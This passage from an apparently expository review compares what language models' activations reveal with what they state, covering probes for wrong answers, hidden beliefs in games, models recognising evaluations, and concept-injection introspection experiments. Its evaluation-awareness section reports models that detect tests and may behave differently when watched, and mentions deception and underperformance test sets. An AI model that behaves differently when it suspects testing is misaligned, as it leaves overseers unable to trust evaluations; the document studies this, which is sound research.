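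Others have found similar weaknesses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined methods for detecting false answers on three sets of factual questions. With labels based on word overlap, one measure of Mistral 7B's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.852 on one set of questions. With a language model judging correctness, it fell to 0.584. Average answer length did about as well as a method based on internal states, with AUCs of 0.721 and 0.747 for Llama and 0.713 and 0.694 for Mistral. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on early layers failed to beat a classifier that saw only the words of the question in 9 of 11 comparisons. (They were predicting how much a model's answers would vary, not whether they were right.)

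This doesn't show that earlier probes were measuring length, because Villuri and colleagues tested their own logic task and didn't rerun the published studies. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), kept only questions for which they could extract a definite answer from the model's text, which should have removed many fragments. The comparison of names in *Inside-Out* is also harder to attribute to length, because the candidates all answered the same question and a language model had judged them.

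Probes have also outperformed some controls. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model had written any code, whether that code would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

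Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared answers both across questions and within the same question. Across questions, log probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did, with AUCs of 0.681 and 0.683. Within the same question, a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the other measures. The sample is small, but in these pairs the activations contained information about the particular answer that the other measures did not capture.

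Some output scores are less informative than others. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a measure of uncertainty based on log probabilities predicted failures by Llama models with an AUC of about 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. This measure reflects how sure the model is of the words it writes, whereas the margin in the logic task compares the two possible verdicts directly. An open-ended question has no such pair of tokens to compare, so a tester can't directly apply the one-number repair to it.

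Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also didn't shift the threshold by changing activations, which would have tested its cause more directly. Their results make the margin, with its threshold corrected, the natural baseline for a probe on a yes-or-no task, but don't show how much of the gap on factual questions has the same cause.

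## Beliefs about games and tests that models do not state

Card players have to estimate what others hold from how they bet. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for estimates of this kind in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. For four of five hidden facts, estimates read from the model's activations were more accurate than its own answers.

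### Three games with something hidden

In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and each combination is worth a number of points listed in a table. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. Generalized Kuhn Poker is a simplified form of poker in which three players each get one private card from a deck of 20 numbered cards. In The Chameleon, a party game, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

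| Game | Hidden fact | How the model stated it | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | The opponent's probability of playing A | Written probabilities | Probe |
| A or B | The Nash equilibrium | Written probabilities | Probe |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Token probabilities | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The chameleon's identity | Token probabilities | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Token probabilities | Model's answer |

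(In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and trained linear probes on 65% of the games. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same history, asked about the hidden fact, and told it to reply with only the answer.

They measured errors in probabilities by total variation distance:

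TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

If the opponent plays A 70% of the time and the estimate is 50%, the distance is 0.2. For the card, the word and the chameleon, the score was the number of correct answers. The paper charts the results without listing the values. The trained probes clearly beat both random guesses and a rule that always gives the most common or average value. The models' answers sometimes barely beat that rule, and did worse than it on the Nash equilibrium.

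To check whether the probe was working out the answers itself, the researchers took Llama's games and trained a linear predictor on the payoffs and moves alone. It was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, so that result says little about what the model had worked out. On the Nash equilibrium, the predictor did no better than chance, while the probe was well above it. If the payoffs to one player are a and b in the top row of the table and c and d in the bottom row, and neither player has a single best move, that player's equilibrium probability of choosing the top row is

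(d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

A linear predictor can't compute a ratio like this from the payoffs, so the model must have done much of the work.

### Why the secret word came out the other way

The secret word is the one case without a trained probe. Each of the 1,168 Chameleon games used a different combination of category and secret word, so a classifier would have had next to no examples of any given word. The researchers instead compared the activations with the model's own embeddings of the 16 words (the lists of numbers that stand for them) and picked the best match. This is close to a logit lens. (The paper's explanation is that the words have no natural order, but neither do the players, and it trained a probe to identify the chameleon.)

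Llama and Qwen could name the secret word more often than untrained matching found it in their activations, so the matching was missing something. This reversal reflects the limits of the method more than the two models. Untrained matching is cruder than a trained probe, and it reads the activations when the model is about to give a clue, not name the secret word.

### What the models' own probabilities leave open

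For the card, the word and the chameleon, the comparison already uses the model's token probabilities, so sampling and formatting can't explain the gap. But Sobotka and colleagues took the option with the highest probability, which can be wrong if the model has a constant preference for some options. A model that always leans towards card 10 will often be wrong, even if its probability for card 17 rises whenever the opponent holds 17. The logic task had only one such offset to correct, while these tasks have up to 20. The researchers don't report correcting them or training a classifier on the token probabilities, so constant preferences could explain some of the apparent gap between internal and stated beliefs.

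The two strategy questions can be scored only on the numbers the model wrote, because there are no token probabilities to compare. The wording of the question about the opponent may also have put the model at a disadvantage, because it asked for the "most likely policy". Suppose the opponent has played once and chosen A. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A evenly from 0 to 1, so the single most likely value is now 100%, but the average of the possible values is two thirds. Over many such games, an answer of 100% is off by 0.33 on average and an answer of two thirds by only 0.20. The probe could learn to give the more cautious estimate from its 2,600 labelled games. The model had no information about how the researchers had chosen the opponents, and may simply have answered the question as worded. The most likely value and the average get closer as the history gets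 longer (games ran to 30 rounds), so the wording probably explains only part of the gap.

The ban on reasoning probably matters too. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in nearly all the games. These are different and stronger models, so the improvement isn't all due to reasoning. For the models that had to answer at once, the activations supported better estimates than the ones they stated. It is unclear whether those models could have stated the better estimates under better questioning.

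### From belief to action

A model can have an accurate estimate of its opponent and not act on it. In the A-or-B game, the researchers calculated the best move given the probe's estimate of the opponent and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The calculated move had the higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored about 34, while best responses to the probe's estimate would have scored about 97.

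This doesn't require a hidden belief, though. Counting the opponent's past moves would have given an estimate almost as good as the probe's. The models would also have done better if they had played the best response to their stated beliefs about the opponent, so a tester who only reads text could see some of the failure.

One cause is a preference for the letter A, which looks like another offset. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but when B was best, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred the letter A, whichever option came first.

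They also added the probe's direction for a different opponent strategy to the activations. In the A-or-B game, this moved the model's play towards what it would do against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near chance. So the model's choice of move depends weakly on what the probe reads. Writing the estimate into the prompt affected the models' moves more, but didn't reliably earn them more points.

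Newer models narrow this gap in easy games. In 8.5% of games with two possible moves, GPT-5.4 mini would have done better by playing the best response to its own stated beliefs. With three moves, the figure was 28.1%.

### Recognising a test

A model can also pick up signs of whether it is in a test or in real use. If it behaves differently in the two, test results won't predict its behaviour with users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference when asked. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

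The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues reported about 0.83 for the best models and about 0.92 for people, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). Li and colleagues picked the questions separately for each model, and found that using one fixed set for all models could lower the AUC by up to 0.08.

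A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and sampled three replies to each prompt. GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies showed any awareness of a test. It found no awareness in 93.9% of replies from Olmo 3 32B, which showed it most often, and none in 99.8% of replies from Nemotron 49B.

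The same models' activations did separate test prompts from real conversations. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", using the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. At the best layer, the probe distinguished MASK prompts from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates this result, and at some layers the probe did worse than chance.

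The rank correlation between how test-like the probe scored a prompt and whether the reply mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The experiment could hardly have shown a strong link, because all 1,000 prompts came from the same test and very few replies scored above zero for mentioning a test. If each reply counts separately, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.4 for Olmo 3 32B and 0.07 for Nemotron.

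In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.3 70B rather than asking it about tests, because the question itself could alert the model that it was being tested. On short texts about testing and deployment, their preferred probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for random directions. They had chosen the probe's layer using the same texts, which raises its score somewhat. When they applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception, it classified as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar.

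Developers' own reports, as these papers describe them, mostly cover models that say they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with a model) reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. A tester can see this problem by reading the model's transcripts, but would not be able to see it that way in the open models from the MASK experiment.

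### A theme or a belief

The probe results from the silent models may not show a belief that they are in a test, because activations also reflect a text's topic and genre. A teacher who asks for help with an exam paper brings up testing in a real conversation, while a well-made test may never mention it. A representation of testing as a theme will respond to the teacher's request, but a model's belief that it is in a test should depend on evidence about its own situation, whatever the topic.

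A probe built from prompts that name a user or an evaluator can't distinguish a model's belief that it is being tested from its recognition of a test's style. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged real users' maths questions when they resembled benchmark problems, as a detector of style would. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* raises the possibility that probes in general are picking up the standard layout of benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues found the separation between test and user prompts in Olmo 3 base models too. Distinguishing a benchmark question from a chat message would help a base model continue a text well, even if it had no belief about who was watching.

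Answers to direct questions have a similar weakness. The transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* came from various models, and all the judges rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The judges were also reading other conversations, which isn't quite the same as recognising their own circumstances.

A fairer experiment would use both tests and real conversations, with half of each about testing and half about something else. If the reading reflects a belief about being tested, it should depend on whether the conversation is a test, not on its topic. Researchers could also check whether the reading changes correctly as evidence comes in.

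The games allow that second check. In one version, the opponent is one of two types, which play A with probabilities of, say, 0.28 and 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each time the opponent plays A, the log odds of the first type should fall by log(0.63 / 0.28) = 0.81. In early rounds, the estimates that Sobotka and colleagues read from Llama's activations moved by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct updates was less than half its initial value. These readings behave like beliefs at first, which nobody has shown for the readings of test recognition discussed here.

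### When the model succeeds and the probe fails

The two-type game also produced the opposite result, with models playing well even when probes were less accurate at identifying the opponent's type. When the prompt stated how often each type plays A, probes on the larger models identified the type with over 75% accuracy. When the models had to derive this from two payoff tables, accuracy fell below 65%, in some cases almost to chance. Yet in a version of this harder condition, Llama chose the best move in 94% of games and Qwen3 32B in 86%, more often than when the types were easy to identify. The researchers suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type, which would mean there was no inferred type for the probes to detect.

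Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, faced this problem from the start. The idea for the study came from rats, whose brain activity at a fork in a maze can represent places further along one path and then the other. Sion gave Gemma 4 31B written mazes with two starting moves, each leading through a series of named states to a reward, and asked for the better move. The model answered correctly on all 60 two-step mazes and 48 of 60 four-step mazes. Sion then searched its activations just before the answer for the second state on the path it didn't choose.

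The probe had to pick this state from six candidates in both of two related mazes. Independent random guesses would be right in both mazes 2.8% of the time. The probe was right in both for 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a classifier given only seven features of the text and the model's choice was right in both for 19.5%.

The probe's failure to find the path Gemma rejects doesn't show that Gemma lacks a representation of it, because when Sion tested the same kind of probe on states given explicitly in the prompt, it failed to find those too. The probe compared activations with each label's embedding out of context, and the labels were arbitrary strings. When Sion replaced the embeddings with activations from the point where the model reads each label, accuracy reached about 96% for the first state on the chosen path and up to 82% for the missing state on the rejected path.

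That success was ambiguous because each maze had only two second-step states, so a probe that detected the chosen state could identify the rejected one by elimination. Explicitly inferring the rejected state this way worked in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for reading it directly.

Sion therefore redesigned the mazes so that the rejected path forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the paired maze, the branches swap roles, while the chosen path and the activations for the two candidate labels stay the same. The new probe picked the correct branch 52.1% of the time, no better than chance. This time the probe had passed its checks, identifying a known state among twelve with 88.6% accuracy and the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6%. When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' activations could differ, it also found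 the rejected branch in 70.3% of cases.

Sion is right not to conclude that the representation is absent, because this last experiment was exploratory, used one model, and probed a single position in the prompt. Gemma may not have to represent the rejected path at that position, since it can find the larger reward and work backwards from it. Gemma's activations predicted its next move with at least 97% accuracy.

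The early failures are the clearer evidence that probes can understate what a model represents. On the twelve-state check, accuracy rose from 39% to 62% and then 75% as the probe's training set grew from about 218 mazes to 421 and 852, although the model did not change. Results can also depend on which tokens are probed. Heidari and colleagues found almost no sign of test recognition at the last token in most layers of Nemotron, but when they averaged over all the tokens, the middle layers did separate tests from real conversations. A negative result is informative only if a probe with the same amount of training can detect comparable information known to be present in the same activations.

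## Injected concepts in Qwen-32B under different questions

When a model doesn't mention being in a test, researchers have no record of its internal state to check this against. With concept injection, they know part of that state because they add a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations. They then ask the model whether it notices. For the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the result depends heavily on the prompt. An injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% after a plain question, and from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt includes some background text.

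### Planting a concept in Claude

The method comes from Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

In an injected trial, the software multiplies this vector by a strength α and adds it to the activations at one layer:

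h′ = h + αv

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues while the model writes its reply.

Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of being in that state, not just from a tendency to say the word. The experiment gives only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

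Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply passed if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept or a close relative. The claim to have noticed something had to come before the concept or together with it. Otherwise a model could pass by talking about bread because of the injection, then inferring from this odd output that bread was the injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, and picking the best combination afterwards inflates the figure a little.

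A model fails under this strict scoring if it detects an injection but names the wrong concept, or if it replies that it has no thoughts.

The wording of the question also affected Claude's answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injected concept and 20% of trials without one, but just two of its 50 replies in the injected trials suggested that it had noticed the concept.

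### Removing the vector before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter by removing the vector before asking the question, and more sensitive by measuring the probability of "yes" instead of waiting for the model to output it.

The design relies on how transformers handle earlier text. For every token, a model stores numbers that the attention mechanism reads when it processes later tokens. (Engineers call this store the KV cache.) A trial then has four steps:

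1. The software adds the concept's vector at layers 21 to 42, out of 64, while the model processes the first message and a short reply that the researchers wrote, a pair of empty brackets.
2. It removes the vector but keeps the stored numbers from that first turn.
3. A second message asks, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?"
4. The researchers begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

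The transcript is identical with and without the injection, so the model can't infer anything from strange wording. Nothing disturbs its activations while it answers either, so any difference in the answer must come from traces in the stored numbers.

The team injected nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and trained ten versions of each vector. According to vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version of the paper, the team chose these concepts from a longer list, partly because the model detected them well. Detection would probably be worse for concepts picked at random.

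After the plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document to the first message. It explains how attention gives a model access to its earlier internal states and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. These probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

The 39.9% is the average probability of "yes", not the share of concepts for which the model would say "yes" under greedy decoding. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post that Pearson-Vogel published as vgel before the paper, gives separate figures for two concepts. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 53% after an injection of "cat" and 20% after "bread", so under greedy decoding the model would answer "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "bread".

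The prompt states that half of the trials are controls, but it also includes the sentence "A concept has been injected into this message and the next, prefilled message", even when this is false. A reader who believed that sentence would always answer "yes", so the model contradicts the prompt when it answers "no" with a probability of 99.8%.

### What the averages imply

Two rough calculations show what the plain question hides. Both are illustrations based on the published averages.

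Suppose a tester can only sample answers and wants an 80% chance of telling 0.2% from 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of answers needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.003, this formula gives about 39,000 answers. A tester who sampled 100 answers in each condition would most likely see no "yes". With the document, the formula gives about 13 answers. Someone who can read the probabilities needs only one run of the model per prompt and vector.

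The second calculation tests whether the document only moved the threshold. If so, the document would add the same amount to the log odds of "yes" (in effect, the margin) in both conditions.

| | No injection | Injection | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.2% (−6.2) | 0.3% (−5.8) | 0.4 |
| With the document | 0.8% (−4.8) | 39.9% (−0.4) | 4.4 |

Without an injection, the document raised the log odds of "yes" by 1.4. The same increase with an injection would have raised "yes" from 0.3% to about 1.2%, but it rose to 39.9%. The document therefore widened the gap between the two conditions as well as shifting the threshold for "yes".

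The gap also grew in vgel's figures for single concepts, from 1.3 to 5.0 for "cat" and from 0.3 to 3.5 for "bread". These figures are a check on the averages, which can mislead here because the log odds of an average differ from the average of the log odds.

It is less clear that the document's content widened the gap. vgel also tried Latin filler text of the same length. For "cat", the probability of "yes" was 0.02% without an injection and 4.2% with one. vgel reads the low 4.2% as a sign that length alone doesn't explain the document's effect. But in log odds, the gap with the filler is 5.4, slightly wider than with the document. Replacing the filler with the document adds 3.6 to the log odds without an injection and 3.3 with one. These increases are almost equal, as we would expect if the document moved the threshold for answering "yes".

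A likely reason is that the software adds the vector at every token of the first message, so a longer message receives it more times. If so, the extra length made the injection easier to detect, and the content of the document made the model more likely to say "yes". This rests on one concept and one vector, and the calculation is worth repeating for all nine.

### A signal that fades before the output

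Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of "yes" across layers. The injection ends at layer 42, but this probability starts to rise only around layer 48. The gap between injected and ordinary trials is widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection comes close to 100% in the best conditions. That probability drops sharply in the last two or three layers.

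The earlier layer plots in vgel's post show two humps for "yes". The first, at layers 46 to 52, appears only with a strong injection and a long document. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, appears in every condition and, to a lesser extent, even without an injection. The final two layers then lower "yes" in every condition. These patterns are a reason for caution about concluding that the model detects the injection at layer 60 and that later layers suppress this information.

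So a high reading at layer 60 is weak evidence of detection by itself, and only the difference between injected and ordinary trials is informative. The last layers may make "yes" less likely on all trials, as a threshold offset would. They don't erase the difference, because a gap of 4.4 in log odds still reaches the output when the document is present. vgel also warns that the logit lens can be misleading, and its known bias towards certain tokens before the end of the network could affect the height of these curves.

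### Picking the concept from a list

A yes-or-no answer doesn't identify the injected concept. According to vgel and colleagues, Qwen couldn't name the concept when it had to come up with the word itself, although Claude had sometimes done so. The team therefore gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", shuffled the list five times, and used the logit lens to read the probability of each number.

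They scored this in bits of mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, leaving out the "no injection" option. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would score log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. With the accurate description of the injection, the score at layer 62 was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits. These three scores are roughly equivalent to narrowing nine concepts down to six, four or five, and three, respectively.

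The 1.05 bits are spread very unevenly.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On average, the right concept gets 30% of the probability, compared with 11% for guessing. "Programming" does so well partly because it is the model's most common answer whatever concept is injected, perhaps because the model was built for writing code. "Love" is better evidence in one respect, because the model answers "Love" eight times as often when that concept is injected as it does on average.

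The vector is gone by the time of the question and the numbers change with every shuffle, so an urge to write the word "love" wouldn't produce the right digit. Something specific to the concept must survive in the stored values. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that such a readout shows that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

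Their own results give some support to the distinction. With the prompt that produced 1.66 bits, the model was no better than guessing at telling injected trials from ordinary ones, although across prompts, better identification went with a higher probability of "yes" after an injection (correlation 0.68). "Cat" shows the opposite pattern. Injecting it raised "yes" to 53% in vgel's test, but the model almost never picked cats from the list.

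### Questions that should not change

To check whether an injection makes the model say "yes" to anything, or just makes it less certain, the team asked unrelated questions in the same set-up. Answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They moved by at most 8.0 points on questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to the question about injection moved by up to 39.1 points in the same comparison, but with several of the documents, answers to the questions the model often gets wrong moved more.

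The questions with obvious answers are a weaker control than they seem, because a probability near 0% or 100% can hardly move. In vgel's version, injecting "cat" raised the average probability of "yes" on questions with an obvious "no" from 0.001% to 0.005%. This is negligible in percentage points but roughly a fivefold rise in the odds, or about 1.6 in log odds. Rounding makes that figure very uncertain, but it is well below the 5.0 for the question about injection. A general push towards "yes" could therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

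The pizza questions are more informative because their baseline is about 50%, where a change of 1.6 in log odds would move a probability by about 33 points. The largest change was 8 points, which suggests that any general push was small, if the individual questions were also near 50% and their changes didn't cancel each other out.

The team also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. Random vectors had an unusually large effect on one prompt, raising "yes" by 10.9 points, but concept vectors raised it by 45.1 there. Ordinary noise is therefore a poor explanation of the effect. The results on the confusing questions are still a problem, because they suggest that an injection can sway any answer the model is unsure of.

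### Twenty-four ways of asking

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four wordings with six backgrounds. In the accurate wording, they told the model that a researcher injects thoughts into its activations. In the false one, they told it that the researcher has fine-tuned its weights. In the vague one, they didn't reveal what the researcher does and asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" In the poetic one, they asked whether anything is echoing. The backgrounds were no text, the document on introspection, Latin filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about balcony gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

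They measured balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P("yes" | injection) + P("no" | no injection)]

When the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, this equals 50% plus half the rise in the probability of "yes". The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% therefore gives 69.6%.

| Wording | No document | Document on introspection | Latin filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50.1% | 70% | 57% or less |
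| False (fine-tuned weights) | About 52% | 84% | 61% or less |
| Vague | 68% | 72–84% | 84.0% |

The vague question with Latin filler scored best. With the same document, a false account of the procedure also scored higher than the true one. So the model doesn't seem to work out what the researchers did to it, and it doesn't need an accurate explanation to score well. Some prompts hurt performance. With the accurate wording and the poetic text, the probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one.

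The vague wording probably works better in part because it makes the question easier. If a trace of "love" is still active, love may well be salient, and the model can report that without detecting that anyone injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this and add two guesses. Mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying that it has internal states. Or the model's computations may represent what is salient more naturally than what somebody did to its activations.

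Balanced accuracy also depends on both how well a prompt separates the trials and where the threshold falls, which the logic task kept separate. The document with the accurate wording produced a gap of 4.4 in log odds and scored 70%. If the threshold were exactly in the middle of that gap, "yes" would have a probability of 90% after an injection and 10% otherwise, and the score would be 90%. The same correction would raise the plain question's score only from 50% to 55%. A low score in the grid can therefore reflect a badly placed threshold as well as a weak trace.

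### Other open models

The team repeated the grid on two larger models with three versions of each vector. Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% with the accurate wording and no document, and between 79% and 94% when any of the documents was added, including the one about gardening. Its best result was 96.6%, from the false wording with the poetic text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports no such effect in this model in a different set-up, which fits their own weak result without a document.

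The document on introspection that had helped Qwen made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. With the accurate wording, Llama's balanced accuracy was 75.2% without a document and 37.9% with this one. The document raised its false positive rate to 97%. By the definition of balanced accuracy, the probability of "yes" after an injection must then have been about 73%, so the injection made "yes" less likely, which moving the threshold couldn't correct.

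Even the comparison between models changed from one version to the next. In the earlier version, which used 16 prompts and one set of vectors, neither larger model responded as strongly overall as the 32B model. In the current version, Qwen2.5-72B has the highest accuracy of the three models.

Results for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B vary considerably with the method. One attempt to repeat Lindsey's test on a compressed version, using two concepts, found no full successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. Weak injections produced coherent replies that didn't mention the concept, and strong ones made the model repeat it in gibberish.

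Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model with 821 concepts and found that it did report injections in its text. The model claimed to detect something in 31.7% of its coherent replies when they injected at layer 30 of 126, but in only 4.3% when they injected at layer 70. It gave no false positives in 50 trials. These detection rates are somewhat inflated, because they kept only the injection strengths at which the best layer produced at least 25% detection.

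The choice of layer explains much of the conflict. The failed attempt used layer 84 for its main test and tried a few others from 70 to 100, following the position that had worked best in Claude. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald's model named the right concept in just 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 coherent replies would contain about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. Many replies were incoherent, which makes zero successes more likely, so the failed attempt is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's results. Still, this model meets Lindsey's full standard far less often than Opus 4.1 does at the layers where Opus performs best.

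Qwen-32B's written answers also understate what can be read from its internal layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in ordinary trials, though an appendix gives far larger factors, and it fell again in the late layers. Qwen3-235B, whose written detection rate peaked at 53.9%, showed the same rise and fall. For unrelated questions with the answer "no", injection tended to lower the ratio. At many layers, however, both models were about as likely to report an injection into some other model, so Lederman and Mahowald trust the reports only at the layers where this didn't happen.

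Detection may not always depend heavily on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts in open models, mainly Gemma3-27B.

Smaller models' written reports have revealed almost nothing about changes to their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the AUC of their reports was 0.5007. A probe detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, but adding a vector to the activations guarantees that there is something for a probe to find. A more interesting result is that Qwen2.5-7B, whose yes-or-no answer never varied, stated lower confidence in that answer after an intervention (AUC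 0.647). Asking a different question therefore recovered a signal without any access to the model's internals.

In models of this size, "yes" answers can become more frequent without the model detecting the injected concept. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the entire increase in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why the signal might fade

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations for the drop in the last layers but test none of them. Post-training may have taught the model that people disapprove when it claims unusual abilities. Pretraining could also be the cause, because its text rarely describes an AI that can inspect its own states, which makes "yes" an unlikely continuation. Or the question may be so unlike anything in training that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

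Evidence from other models is mixed but favours post-training as at least part of the answer. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. Variants trained to avoid refusals sometimes detected more injections, but several also had many more false positives, so the improvement seems partly due to a lower threshold for reporting an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces Gemma's default "no" to particular internal features. Yet Lindsey's base models, which had no post-training, also made many false claims and did no better overall than guessing. Post-training may both enable a model to report accurately and discourage it from doing so.

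The Qwen experiments can't settle this. They measure where the signal rises and falls, but they don't alter the late layers to see how that affects the answer. They use nine hand-picked concepts and, for the main results, one model from 2024. They also don't test whether the model can distinguish an injection from an unusual input, so it may be detecting only that something is irregular.

Running the same protocol on the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would help distinguish between some of the explanations. If "yes" rose and fell in the same way, post-training couldn't be the cause of the fading. If it rose and stayed high only after real injections, post-training would be the likely cause. If it never rose, the base model would have nothing to suppress, and the next step would be to examine what post-training adds.

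## Changing Gemma3-27B to get the report

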